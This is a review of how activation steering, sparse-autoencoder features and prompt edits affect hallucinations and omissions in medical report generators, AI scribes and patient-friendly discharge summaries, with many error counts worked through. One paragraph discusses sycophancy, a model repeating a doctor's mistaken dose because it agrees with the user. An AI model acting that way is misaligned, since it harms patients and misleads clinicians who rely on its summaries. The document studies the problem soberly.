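In the last row, where steering strength is zero, both hallucination measures match the unsteered model to four decimal places, yet F1 is 0.07 higher, nearly three-quarters of the largest gain. Li and colleagues don't explain this difference. If the zero-strength row is the fairer baseline, the clinical benefit of steering is closer to 0.03 than to 0.10.

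The sample reports are also less reassuring than the averages. In one case the radiologist reported free air in the abdomen, fluid in the lungs, some collapsed lung tissue and small effusions. The unsteered model missed the free air but mentioned the fluid in the lungs, which it described as progressing. Steering the model away from a phrase removed any mention of that fluid, which is an omission by the definitions used so far. The steered report also places the tip of a catheter in a different vein. It did get the size of the effusions right, and the clinical F1 for this case still rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.85.

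In all four published cases, the steered report is much shorter than the unsteered one. One went from five sentences to a single line, "mild pulmonary edema with bilateral pleural effusions", and no longer mentioned a severely enlarged heart or a pacemaker. The radiologist's report was also short, so brevity may have improved the score. A shorter report also has less room for comparisons, and Li and colleagues did not test a vector that only shortens the text.

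The vector from MIMIC-CXR also reduced hallucination scores on two other collections. On CheXpert Plus, the score fell by 31.3% and F1 rose slightly, but the share of comparison words went up. On IU-Xray, the score fell by 37.3% and F1 barely changed. The best setting was λ = −0.5 at the attention outputs for CheXpert Plus and λ = −0.1 across all layers for IU-Xray. A hospital could perhaps reuse the vector, but it would have to find its own steering strength and injection point.

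Changing the model was harder. On a smaller image-and-text model, the orthogonalized vector made the hallucination score worse at every reported setting. A vector from 50 hand-picked pairs, which differed by single words, lowered the score from 0.2703 to 0.2220. Steering did not change LLaVA-Med's results. Li and colleagues attribute this to LLaVA-Med taking in images only at the start of the input instead of feeding them into every layer. A simpler explanation is that there was little to remove, since LLaVA-Med's hallucination score was only 0.0505 before steering and its share of comparison words was zero.

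In a control experiment, Li and colleagues estimated a set of "writing style" directions from reports without comparisons and projected them out of the simple vector. If style and meaning were separate, the resulting vector should have worked at least as well as the original. It worked worse, and they conclude that the meaning of historical comparisons and writing style are entangled inside the model.

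### Looking for cleaner directions in MAIRA-2

Another way to address entanglement is to train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction, with a number for how active it is at a given token. Ideally, each feature represents one concept, such as "pleural effusion" or "comparison with an earlier scan", and researchers could turn it up or down without changing the others.

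Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, applied sparse autoencoders to MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that writes the findings section of chest X-ray reports. Their dictionary had 16,384 features. A language model labelled each feature from text where it was active, and the researchers tested how well the label predicted where else the feature would be active. Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75, and almost half did no better than chance.

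The researchers steered reports for 7,906 X-ray studies with a selection of the well-labelled features, adding each feature's direction at every token with a strength of 10. Another language model compared the reports with and without steering, and scored both changes related to the feature and all other significant changes. Off-target changes were more common than intended ones. Even for the best feature, only 11.3% of reports changed in the intended way without other significant changes. For some features, more than half the reports had off-target changes and almost none had the intended one. Across all features, about 35% of reports didn't change.

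In the worst published example, steering a feature labelled "Immediate notification of findings by telephone upon discovery" changed the report's clinical findings. The label seems to describe an administrative detail that a hospital might want to add or remove. The unsteered report said there was no pneumothorax (air around the lung that can collapse it). The steered report described a small pneumothorax on the right, a new effusion on the left and "tips in the esophagus". It did not mention a phone call.

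Steering with another feature, which detects pleural effusions, added an effusion to a report, as intended. But it also changed a patch that "may represent an area of developing infection" to one that "may reflect atelectasis" (a partly collapsed lung), with infection mentioned only as a possibility that could not be excluded. The judge gave this an off-target score of only 0.2.

Even the example that Bouzid and colleagues present as clean has a problem. The feature corresponds to describing findings without comparing them to earlier images, which Li and colleagues also wanted. Steering changed "Cardiomediastinal and hilar silhouettes are unchanged" to "unremarkable". "Unremarkable" means that the outlines of the heart and central chest look normal, but unchanged outlines can be abnormal, for instance if the heart was already enlarged in the earlier image. The judge gave the report a perfect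 1.0 for the intended change and 0.0 for side effects. A checker that accepts this swap would probably also accept "benign" for "likely benign".

Some of the changes counted as off-target are less serious than they sound. When the original report read only "No significant interval change" and the steered one described the lungs in detail, the judge recorded a large change even if both were correct. Bouzid and colleagues leave open whether the autoencoder, the steering or the scoring is at fault. They suggest that better methods would need to determine which tokens to modify and by how much.

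### Fewer missed findings, more invented ones

Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, chose features by their effects instead of their labels. They switched off about 500 candidate features per layer, one at a time, and counted the errors in reports on 100 validation cases. They put a feature on a "suppress" list if errors fell without it and on a "boost" list if errors rose.

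As the model writes a report, the software sets the suppressed features to zero and doubles the boosted ones. It then multiplies the resulting change by λ and adds it to the activation. Suppose a harmful feature to be suppressed has direction (1, 0) and activity 3, and a helpful feature to be boosted has direction (0, 1) and activity 2. The change is (−3, 2), so at λ = 0.2 the software adds (−0.6, 0.4). It adds nothing at tokens where neither feature is active, which is an advantage over a fixed steering vector.

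The method raised the average quality score of three radiology models, by 5.4% for RadVLM, 7.2% for LLaVA-Rad and 17.0% for CheXOne. The clinically significant errors in RadVLM's reports on 3,314 test X-rays, as identified by an automated judge called GREEN, did not show a matching improvement.

| Error | Without steering | With steering | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing finding | 7,888 | 7,234 | −654 |
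| False finding | 5,305 | 6,417 | +1,112 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 | 1,208 | +168 |
| Wrong severity | 881 | 953 | +72 |
| False comparison | 194 | 136 | −58 |
| Missing comparison | 71 | 66 | −5 |
| Total | 15,379 | 16,014 | +635 |

The steered model made more errors in total but got a better GREEN score, which is the number of correct findings divided by the sum of correct findings and errors. A report with two correct findings and three missing ones scores 2/5, or 0.40. If steering recovers one missing finding and invents two others, the report has three correct findings and four errors, and scores 3/7, or about 0.43.

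Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off, which they describe as more complete reporting with some repeated stock phrases. They suggest that a hospital with less tolerance for false findings could adjust the steering strength. Whether recovering 654 findings is worth adding 1,112 false ones depends on which findings they are. A missed lung mass is worse than an invented patch of scarring, but each counts as one error. The balance was better on IU-Xray, where the same features and settings led to 850 fewer missing findings and 713 fewer errors overall.

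The paper also found no single "hallucination direction" that could be turned down. Switching off one feature increased missing findings but reduced location errors. In one layer, 80 of the 500 candidate features reduced false findings but increased missing ones when switched off. A hospital that wants fewer omissions and fewer hallucinations may need to adjust the same feature in opposite directions.

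The boost features influenced similar kinds of error in all three models, with an overlap of about 65 to 75%. The suppress features overlapped by only 41 to 58%, and for one pair of models their effects had little in common. So a list of features that improve reports might carry over to a new model, at least as a starting point, but researchers would have to identify the features that cause hallucinations separately for each model.

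### Steering medical answers

Experiments with medical questions also raise doubts about whether steering works through the property it is supposed to control. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) steered a model that answers yes or no when asked whether an X-ray shows pneumonia. A "pneumonia" vector improved the F1 score, but so did a vector that only pushed the model towards one of the two answers. The improvement therefore came at least partly from a change in how readily the model said yes, rather than from better medical skill. Style experiments need a similar control, since a vector for "simple language" might get its readability score just by making summaries shorter.

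Detecting an error inside a model is also easier than correcting it. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) found activation patterns that distinguish hallucinated medical answers from correct ones. The researchers then tried steering through the neurons most associated with hallucination, along the strongest overall pattern, and with a difference-of-means vector. None of these methods reduced hallucination. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a similar failure with fixed vectors on medical exam questions. Its unsteered accuracy varied between 64.0% and 67.4% from run to run, so a gain of two or three points in a single comparison would be weak evidence of improvement.

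*Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) also uses steering to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user suggests. If a doctor's instruction contains a mistake, such as the wrong dose, a sycophantic model could repeat it in the summary instead of using the dose in the record. But agreeing with a wrong hint in an exam question is a simpler behaviour than writing a letter, and a model that resists the hint could still write a letter that leaves out the need for a repeat scan.

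The tools for steering medical models are becoming easier to get. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) studied MedGemma-4B, a small open-weight medical model from Google. It found that sparse autoencoders built for Google's Gemma models could reconstruct MedGemma's activations almost perfectly, so a hospital might not have to train its own. MedGemma also changed its yes-or-no answer for 14.6% of chest X-ray questions when the researchers rephrased them. To make its answers more consistent, they used a light form of retraining rather than steering.

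### No direct test on summaries or letters

No published study appears to have tested activation steering on discharge summaries, clinic letters or plain-language versions of a patient's record. In one of the nearest experiments, Braun and colleagues steered the readability of summaries of news, chats and scientific papers. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) steered empathy in replies to people seeking support, which is close to the warmth a hospital might want, but those replies did not have to match a medical record. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced activations to change the gender of patients in short clinical stories, which altered the content of clinical text rather than its style.

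Researchers working on clinical summaries mostly use methods other than activation steering. Koraş and colleagues changed the training data to give clinicians control over discharge text. *AgenticSum* (2026) has a model check its draft against the record and rewrite unsupported passages, although it can still miss subtle omissions. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026), training a model on clinician-written summaries nearly doubled its hallucinations, to 57, while using a hallucination detector to guide revisions cut them to 22.

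The radiology results could overstate the risk of steering summaries. A report generator has to infer from an image whether there is an effusion, and when its prediction is uncertain, a small amount of steering may change the answer. A model summarizing a record can copy "no effusion" from the text. On the other hand, a patient summary needs larger changes of style than the removal of "unchanged", and it contains doses, dates and appointments that chest X-ray reports rarely include. None of these experiments tested whether steering preserves those details.

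A direct test would also need more than one score. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviewed 116 works and concluded that researchers should measure faithfulness to the source, factual correctness, informativeness and coverage separately. For example, the average quality of RadVLM's reports rose even though false findings increased by a fifth.

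It would also need a prompt as a baseline. Li and colleagues put considerable effort into stopping a model from mentioning earlier scans, but did not report what happens if the prompt simply says there are none. Some radiology models may be too specialized to follow such an instruction, but the general-purpose models that write discharge summaries usually can.

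## Prompt revisions and error counts in clinical notes

Most hospitals can steer a summary only through the prompt, so they need to know how editing the prompt affects the facts in the summary. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) revised the instructions for an AI scribe many times and had doctors count the errors in the resulting notes. All the authors worked for Tortus, the London company that makes the scribe, and one is its chief executive.

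### Counting errors sentence by sentence

The team ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each. Nearly all the transcripts came from PriMock, a public collection of mock appointments with family doctors. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote most of the notes. Two doctors from a pool of 50 checked each note against its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

A sentence in the note counted as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it. A clinically relevant sentence in the transcript counted as an omission if the note left it out. The doctors rated an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

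Asgari and colleagues divide hallucinations into four types. The examples here are invented and refer to the patient with atrial fibrillation and a lung nodule.

| Type | Meaning | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The source contains no such information | 82 | "Blood test booked for Monday" |
| Negation | The note denies a relevant fact | 56 | "No repeat CT needed" |
| Contextual | The note mixes unrelated topics | 33 | "Apixaban started for the lung nodule" |
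| Causality | The note gives a cause that nobody stated | 20 | "Atrial fibrillation due to stress" |

This is a broader use of "hallucination" than that of Williams and colleagues, who would call "No repeat CT needed" an inaccuracy.

The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) and rated 84 of them (44%) as major. They also found that the notes omitted 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) and rated 286 of these omissions (16.7%) as major.

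The hallucination and omission rates are hard to compare because the first is a share of the note and the second is a share of everything said in the consultation. On average, each note had about 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions. Asgari and colleagues rightly warn that a single hallucination is more likely to cause harm than a single omission, since a larger share of hallucinations are major. But there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so a hospital that looked only for invented facts would miss most of the major errors.

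Major hallucinations were most common in the plan section (21%), where colleagues and patients look for next steps. Most of the negation errors were there too. Of the major omissions, 55% concerned the patient's current problem and 35% concerned medical history, medicines, allergies, or family and social background.

The 1.47% figure averages results from good and bad prompts, so it is not the error rate of any one product. The total of 450 notes also seems to include 25 that clinicians wrote for comparison. One failed experiment produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations.

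Tortus staff designed the prompts and reviewed the doctors' labels, so the people who settled disputed errors had an interest in low counts. The company also uses the work in its marketing. A preface to one circulated copy of the paper by Asgari and colleagues promotes the scribe as offering "real-time safety assurance". In the company's favour, the paper describes several changes that made the notes worse.

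### Three changes to the prompt

The following counts are for 25 notes per version. The numbers in brackets are those of the experiments.

| Version | Hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt (3) | 9 | 24 | 114 |
| Structured prompt, revised (8) | 8 | 10 | 74 |
| Facts extracted first (5) | 54 | 47 | 188 |
| Form-filling, first version (6) | 4 | 61 | 130 |
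| Form-filling, last version (11) | 3 | 0 | 54 |

The original structured prompt had a note template, a short list of style preferences and a warning that "every decision you take is life or death". The revised prompt had no warning, a new template and a longer list of style rules, and it let the model mark a problem's status as "unknown". Major omissions fell from 24 to 10 and major hallucinations from 4 to 1.

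Several of the new rules in what Asgari and colleagues call a style update are about content. The model had to include all important negations, preserve quantities, and list every medicine with its dose, frequency and purpose. These rules would protect "no history of bleeding" and "5 mg twice daily" in the invented record, and they probably explain much of the improvement.

Asgari and colleagues report a 75% fall in major hallucinations, but this was a fall from four to one and could easily be due to chance. If both prompts were equally likely to cause major hallucinations, five of them would split at least that unevenly about 38% of the time. The fall in major omissions, from 24 to 10, is harder to attribute to chance. If omissions were independent and equally likely under both prompts, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. They probably aren't independent,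 because a model that skips a topic can omit several sentences at once, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the 2% figure implies.

It is also unclear which edit helped, because these two prompts differ in their template, style rules and warnings, although the team aimed to change one thing at a time. The new list includes both "Be ultra-concise" and "Be highly detailed". GPT-4 worked despite this conflict, but another model might resolve it differently.

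The second change made the notes much worse. The model first extracted a list of short facts from the transcript, then wrote the note from that list instead of directly from the transcript. Compared with the original structured prompt, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47, and the team rejected the method without a safety assessment.

Asgari and colleagues don't explain the failure. One possible reason is that mistakes in the list carry over into the note. If the first step reduces "no history of bleeding" to "bleeding", the second step can't correct the error because it doesn't include the transcript. Facts are also easier to combine wrongly without their context.

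The third change involved form-filling, where the model answers in labelled fields that a hospital's record system can import. The first version produced four hallucinations but 61 major omissions, so a team that counted only hallucinations would have ranked it among the best prompts. Over several revisions, the team added the same style rules and limited the note to four headings. Major omissions fell to zero. Hallucinations fell from four to three, and two of those three were major.

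All these prompts were for terse notes that doctors would read. None were meant to produce plain language for patients, and simplifying a record causes errors of its own.

Another London team's results show that a prompt revision can easily look better than it is. In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026) asked junior doctors at Imperial College Healthcare, a group of five hospitals, whether they would sign discharge summaries written by GPT-4. The doctors refused to sign 20 of 43 summaries (47%) written with the first prompt and 7 of 39 (18%) written with a revised one.

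However, the first form offered only "yes" and "no", and the second added "yes, with minor changes". The share of plain "yes" answers rose only from 53% to 54%. Many of the doctors who chose the new option might have either signed or refused if they had been given the first form. The team had also removed some less useful notes from the model's input and added four worked examples to the prompt. Carenzo and colleagues point out the change in answer options and suggest only that the new prompt may have helped.

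### Retesting after an edit

Even when a prompt has separate lines for length, tone and medicines, each line can affect every token of the summary. Editing one line can therefore change text that seems unrelated to it.

Suppose the model has written "The nodule is" and gives "likely" a probability of 0.41 and "benign" 0.40 as the next token. The software is set to pick the most probable token, so it writes "likely". Someone then adds an instruction to keep sentences short, leaving the information about the scan unchanged. This lowers the probability of "likely" to 0.40 and raises that of "benign" to 0.41, so the software now writes "benign".

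The Tortus experiments included larger changes of this kind. According to an earlier version of the paper by Asgari and colleagues, the revised structured prompt reduced omissions, but minor hallucinations rose from five to seven. The team later tried a new way of generating notes from templates, which produced more major hallucinations and minor omissions than the revised structured prompt. A hospital that adds "use a warmer tone" to its prompt therefore has to check the doses, negations and follow-up plans again, as well as the tone.

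Twenty-five notes are too few to reliably detect major hallucinations caused by a new prompt. If the prompt causes one in every 25 notes on average, the chance that a test of 25 notes finds none is 0.96²⁵, or about 36%. A hospital would need to test 74 notes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. It would usually need more to show that one prompt is better than another.

Prompts should also be tested on notes that weren't used to develop them. Asgari and colleagues revised and tested their prompts on the same consultations, so some of the improvement may be specific to those consultations. Williams and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of emergency department summaries by developing the prompt on 100 visits and testing it on another 100.

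Rewording a prompt could affect the output even if the meaning stays the same. Asgari and colleagues cite Med-HALT, a test of medical question answering in which models' accuracy varied significantly with the prompt. Rephrasing also changed some of MedGemma's yes-or-no answers about chest X-rays. Neither result measures how rewording the instructions affects a summary. A summary can change in many more places than these answers can, but many of those changes would be harmless, such as "started on apixaban" instead of "apixaban started".

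A test of rewording a prompt would first have to measure how much summaries vary when the prompt stays the same. An August 2026 preprint by Bodanki and colleagues offers some evidence from a summary tool made by Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the researchers compared 385 pairs of summaries, each pair consisting of a summary and a regenerated version of it. Only 32.7% of the pairs had identical text, and 37.9% had the same meaning.

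Some of these differences may have been small or justified, for example if new notes had entered the record between the two runs. But such differences make it hard to judge a prompt from one summary per patient. If a hospital rewords an instruction and 60% of its summaries change in meaning, the new wording may have had no effect. To find out, the hospital would have to generate several summaries per patient with each wording and check whether summaries from different wordings differ more than summaries from the same wording.

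### Error rates per sentence and per summary

A rate of 1.47% sounds low, but a patient receives a whole document. If each sentence has a probability p of containing a hallucination and the errors are independent, the chance that a note of n sentences contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

About 26% of 20-sentence notes (1 − 0.9853²⁰) would contain at least one hallucination. About 12% would contain a major hallucination, based on a rate of 84 in 12,999 sentences.

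Independence means that an error in one sentence doesn't change the chance of an error in the next. This is doubtful, since a model that gets the diagnosis wrong may also get the treatment and follow-up wrong. If hallucinations always came in groups of three, only about 10% of notes would contain any at the same rate per sentence, but those notes would be much worse.

The same formula helps compare studies that use different units. Williams and colleagues found hallucinations in 42% of the summaries that GPT-4 wrote for 100 emergency visits at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). If each summary had 20 sentences and the errors were independent, that rate would correspond to about 2.7% of sentences, less than twice the Tortus rate of 1.47%.

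GPT-4 hallucinated even though the UCSF prompt told it not to include any information that was absent from the doctor's note. In 15 of the 48 hallucinations the researchers classified, it had filled in a gap left when they removed identifying details from the notes. One such error turned a migraine into vertigo, "likely due to a stroke". Real records would not have these gaps, but another 11 hallucinations were invented follow-up appointments, which could also occur in summaries of real records.

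GPT-4 also omitted relevant information from 47% of the summaries. Only 33% of its summaries had no errors, compared with 10% for the older GPT-3.5. Most errors were minor, averaging 0.57 on a scale of potential harm from 0 to 7. Both models date from 2023, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

The Epic tool was used much more recently, and its figures are less encouraging. Bodanki and colleagues had a program split 671 summaries into 40,452 single facts and check each one against the record. It flagged 11.79% as hallucinations. The average summary had about 60 facts, of which the program flagged about seven, so if the errors were at all evenly spread, nearly every summary contained at least one. The title of the article by Yesil Science could suggest that only about one summary in eight did.

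The program makes mistakes. In a test on five summaries, it agreed with doctors on about 97% of the facts, so they would disagree on roughly two facts in a 60-fact summary. If most of these disagreements were false alarms, the true error rate would be several points lower. Five summaries is also a small sample for judging the program.

The tool used only 5.8% of the available notes on average. Hospital records contain a lot of repetition, so a good summary doesn't need every note. But if a repeat CT is mentioned only in a note the model never receives, changing the prompt's style rules can't add it to the summary.

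Published hallucination rates vary even more widely than these, from 1.47% to 61.6% according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summarization. The lowest figure matches the Tortus rate per sentence. Some of the variation must come from differences between models and documents, but some probably comes from mixing rates per sentence, per fact and per whole summary.

### Errors in summaries that doctors write

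Doctors make mistakes in summaries too. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study by Moramarco and colleagues in which human-written notes averaged one error and four omissions, and conclude that their own best prompts can bring errors below human levels.

The comparison in the abstract favors the model because it counts only the model's major errors but all the errors in the human notes. With minor errors included, the revised structured prompt produced about 0.3 hallucinations and 3.4 omissions per note, which is still better than the human notes, but only slightly better on omissions. The last form-filling prompt produced about 2.2 omissions per note. Tortus also had clinicians write notes from the transcripts, and these contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's notes but fewer omissions.

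In a second UCSF study, *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 senior doctors assessed summaries of 100 real hospital stays without knowing whether a doctor or a model had written them. They found no difference in overall quality. The model's summaries contained more errors, particularly omissions and inaccuracies, but the doctors' summaries were just as likely to include claims that the record did not support.

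The trade publication Healthcare Innovation quotes the researchers' possible explanations for this. A doctor may have misremembered events, or may have known something that nobody had yet written down. For example, a doctor might speak to the family on the way out and add to the summary that the patient's daughter will help with her tablets. A reviewer with only the record would count this as a hallucination, even though the doctor, unlike a model that wrote the same sentence, had not made it up.

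Other comparisons suggest that a model's summary can be neater but less reliable. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small et al., 2025) found that the model's drafts needed less editing than doctors' drafts to reach a set standard but contained more made-up statements.

A larger study in the Netherlands found a similar pattern. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries from 16 departments of a hospital in Groningen. In each pair, a doctor wrote one summary and GPT-4o wrote the other through a tool built into the hospital's record system. Two clinicians rated both without knowing which was which. GPT-4o's summaries scored lower for completeness, higher for conciseness and about the same for correctness. The median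 total score was 14 out of 15 for both.

The total scores were equal, but the reviewers trusted the doctors' summaries more often. Both reviewers said they would trust the doctor's summary for routine use in 95.5% of cases, compared with 85.3% for the model's. At least one reviewer would not trust 43 of the model's summaries and 13 of the doctors'. In a total score, points for brevity can offset points lost for a missing fact, even though brevity doesn't help a family doctor who needs that fact.

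Mehri and colleagues tested the summaries exactly as the model wrote them. Doctors have to review and edit the drafts in routine use at the hospital, but the study did not measure whether they would catch the errors. It also provides little evidence about how sensitive the tool is to its prompt, because the supplier wrote the prompt and keeps it secret, every department used the same one, and the researchers generated only one summary per patient. A hospital in this position can test the tool's output but not the effect of rewording the prompt.

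The most favourable results for AI come from London. *Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries* (Goldsmith et al., 2026) evaluated summaries from the same five hospitals as the Imperial pilot. The model was GPT-4o mini, and clinicians had helped to design its prompt. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports on 645 summaries by the model and 649 by clinicians. Reviewers were 22.2 percentage points more likely to accept the model's summaries with minor edits or none than the clinicians' summaries.

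They also scored each summary for the harm that missing or incorrect information could cause.

| Share scoring 3 or higher for potential harm | Model | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the hospital stay | 26.2% | 45.1% |
| Requested actions and plans after discharge | 26.8% | 51.5% |

The London and Dutch results may not conflict, because the models, prompts and doctors' summaries were different. The Dutch team used only cases with a finished letter from a doctor, about 300 of the 1,065 patients who went home that week, and these letters may have been better than average. In London, about half of the clinicians' plans scored 3 or higher for potential harm, which is an easier standard to beat. The London patients had a median stay of three days, so the results there may not apply to long and complicated admissions.

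A hospital can't tell from either study whether a model would write better discharge summaries than its doctors do. To find out, it would have to check a sample of its doctors' summaries against the records the same way it checks the model's. Even in London, where the model did much better than the clinicians, more than a quarter of the model's plans scored 3 or higher for potential harm.

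## Readability control in hospital records rewritten for patients

Hospitals rewrite records in simpler language to help patients understand them better. Most researchers measure whether a readability score improves, which is easier to test than understanding. Many also ask doctors whether the rewrite kept the facts, and a few check whether readers understand more. A good result on one of these measures doesn't guarantee a good result on the others.

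### What a reading grade measures

The American Medical Association recommends writing health information for patients at or below a sixth-grade level (ages 11 to 12). *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries* (Rust, Frings and colleagues, 2025) applied this target to German hospital letters because Germany has no readability guideline for them. The paper puts the average American adult's reading level at eighth grade, two grades above that limit.

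The international plain-language standard, ISO 24495-1, takes a broader approach. Lourdes Moreno, a computer scientist at Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, explains in Healthcare in Europe's *AI tools to simplify medical reports for patients* (2026) that plain language requires writers to organize the content, adapt specialist terms and guide readers to the information they need, as well as use short sentences and simple words.

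A school grade is much easier to compute. The most common formula is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The invented record from the first section begins with "New atrial fibrillation." These three words have eight syllables, so the grade is 0.39 × 3 + 11.8 × 8/3 − 15.59, or 17.0, roughly postgraduate level. The simplified version, "You have an uneven heartbeat", also has eight syllables but in five words, so its grade is 0.39 × 5 + 11.8 × 8/5 − 15.59, or 5.2.

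Nothing in the formula depends on whether the sentence is true.

| Sentence | Matches the record? | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| "You have an uneven heartbeat." | Yes | 5.2 |
| "You have an even heartbeat." | No | 2.9 |
| "It is probably harmless." (the nodule) | Yes | 6.6 |
| "It is completely harmless." | No | 6.6 |
| "It is harmless." | No | 1.3 |

Replacing "probably" with "completely" leaves the score unchanged, and deleting "probably" lowers it by more than five grades. The effect is smaller in a full letter, where one word changes the average less. But a developer who picks the prompt whose output has the lowest grade will tend to favour prompts that drop such words.

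The formula also underrates the difficulty of hospital shorthand. "Repeat CT in 6 months" has a grade of only 2.9 if you count the syllables as read aloud, yet some patients won't know what a CT is. A related score, Flesch Reading Ease, uses the same two ratios but rises as a text gets easier, so it has the same weaknesses.

### Sixth-grade summaries in New York

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence to Transform Inpatient Discharge Summaries to Patient-Friendly Language*, Zaretsky, Kim and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rewrite 50 real discharge summaries from NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group. The doctors on the team spent six weeks trying hundreds of versions of the prompt, aiming for a one-page summary at a sixth-grade reading level.

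| Average | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 1,520 | 338 |
| School grade | 11.0 ± 1.5 | 6.2 ± 0.5 |
| Reading Ease | 35.5 ± 9.8 | 69.5 ± 3.2 |

The figures after the ± sign are standard deviations. If the grades follow a normal distribution, about 95% of the rewritten summaries fall between 5.2 and 7.2. The prompt therefore controlled the score well for individual patients, and much more consistently than readability steering vectors did on news summaries. However, GPT-4 is far larger than the models in those tests.

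The summaries did less well on factual accuracy. Two junior doctors checked each summary against the original, giving 100 reviews. They rated the summary completely correct in only 54 reviews and complete in 56, and they raised a safety concern in 18. Because each summary had two reviews, those 18 could concern between nine and 18 summaries.

The accuracy figure is unreliable because the two doctors reviewing the summaries agreed on whether a summary was completely correct only 48% of the time. If each had said "yes" at random 54% of the time, they would have agreed about 50% of the time (0.54² + 0.46²). The study therefore shows that doctors objected to many of the summaries, but it doesn't reliably identify which ones were wrong.

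Of the 46 reviews that found an inaccuracy, 24 described an omission and four described a hallucination. Of the 43 reviews of cases where the patient had a procedure, 17 found the account of it incomplete. Zaretsky and colleagues think much of this came from tuning the prompt for readability, since short sentences in a short document leave little room to describe a complicated illness.

The team deliberately left diagnostic studies out of the patient version and removed them from the text before the model received it. One reviewer reported a safety risk because a summary omitted two nonspecific imaging findings. The lung nodule in the invented record is this kind of finding. NYU gives patients their instructions in a separate document, which might mention the repeat scan, but the summary might never explain what the scan is for.

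Zaretsky and colleagues worry more about hallucinations than omissions because patients also have access to the original summary. That access is only a partial safeguard, since a patient who needs the 338-word version is unlikely to find a missing fact in 1,520 words of medical prose and has no particular reason to look for it.

### Simplifying a letter whole or in sections

Rust and colleagues compared two ways of prompting GPT-4o to simplify 20 German cardiology discharge summaries. They pasted in either the whole text at once or the diagnoses, the account of the hospital stay, the medicines and the recommendations one after another in the same chat. Twelve doctors rated the results, three per text. The percentages below are the shares of 60 ratings in which a doctor agreed or strongly agreed.

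| | Original | Whole text | Section by section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 287 | 381.5 | 866 |
| School grade (Vienna formula) | 13.9 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Correct | – | 85% | 80% |
| Complete | – | 78% | 92% |
| Harmless | – | 83% | 88% |
| Comprehensible to patients | – | 88% | 97% |

Working section by section seems to make the rewritten records more complete but somewhat less correct. The difference in correctness is only three ratings out of 60 and could easily be chance. The gain in completeness is larger and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). It also fits the finding that the model dropped medication doses only when it received the whole text. A model that receives the list of medicines as a separate task has less opportunity to skip it.

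The section-by-section versions were three times as long as the originals, and some of the doctors thought the extra length could be a problem for patients. Readability formulas ignore document length, so an 866-word letter scores as slightly easier to read than a 381-word one.

Neither of these prompts came close to a sixth-grade reading level. The NYU prompt did, but its summaries were less than a quarter as long as the originals and left out a lot. The two studies differ in language, model, readability formula and prompt, so comparing them can't establish how much information is lost with each drop in grade level. Both teams suspect that pushing a complex record to a low grade level removes important information. If they are right, a hospital may do better to accept a somewhat higher grade level and keep the doses in the summary.

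### What goes wrong when a model simplifies

The doctors' comments in these two studies describe errors caused by replacing precise terms with vague ones. One NYU summary told a patient that the hospital "gave water pills for heart problems". Each word is defensible, but the sentence could mislead the patient about their diagnosis. A reviewer pointed out that it sounds like worsening heart failure, when the patient was only resuming medicines from home.

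In the German study, GPT-4o described atrial flutter, a specific rhythm disorder, as "a different heartbeat", which one doctor found too superficial. It also described a common, harmless opening between two heart chambers as "a small hole in your heart", which another doctor thought would frighten people. In a third letter it described a past blockage as current, and the reviewer corrected it: "2 vessels WERE blocked, not ARE blocked". Rust and colleagues suspect that the model confused past and present because they had removed the dates to protect patients' privacy, so this error may be rarer with complete records.

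Smaller models make similar mistakes even after training for the task. Researchers at Universidad Carlos III took 50 reports based on clinical cases from a Spanish society of family doctors. Experts in accessible writing produced three plain versions of each, and the researchers used these 150 texts to train and test models with one to seven billion parameters. According to Healthcare in Europe, which carries the university's account of the study in *Scientific Reports*, three kinds of error occurred in all four model families:

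- oversimplification, where the text loses clinical details that the patient needs
- hallucination, which here includes altered information as well as invented information
- incoherence, where sentences are fragmented or jump abruptly from one point to another.

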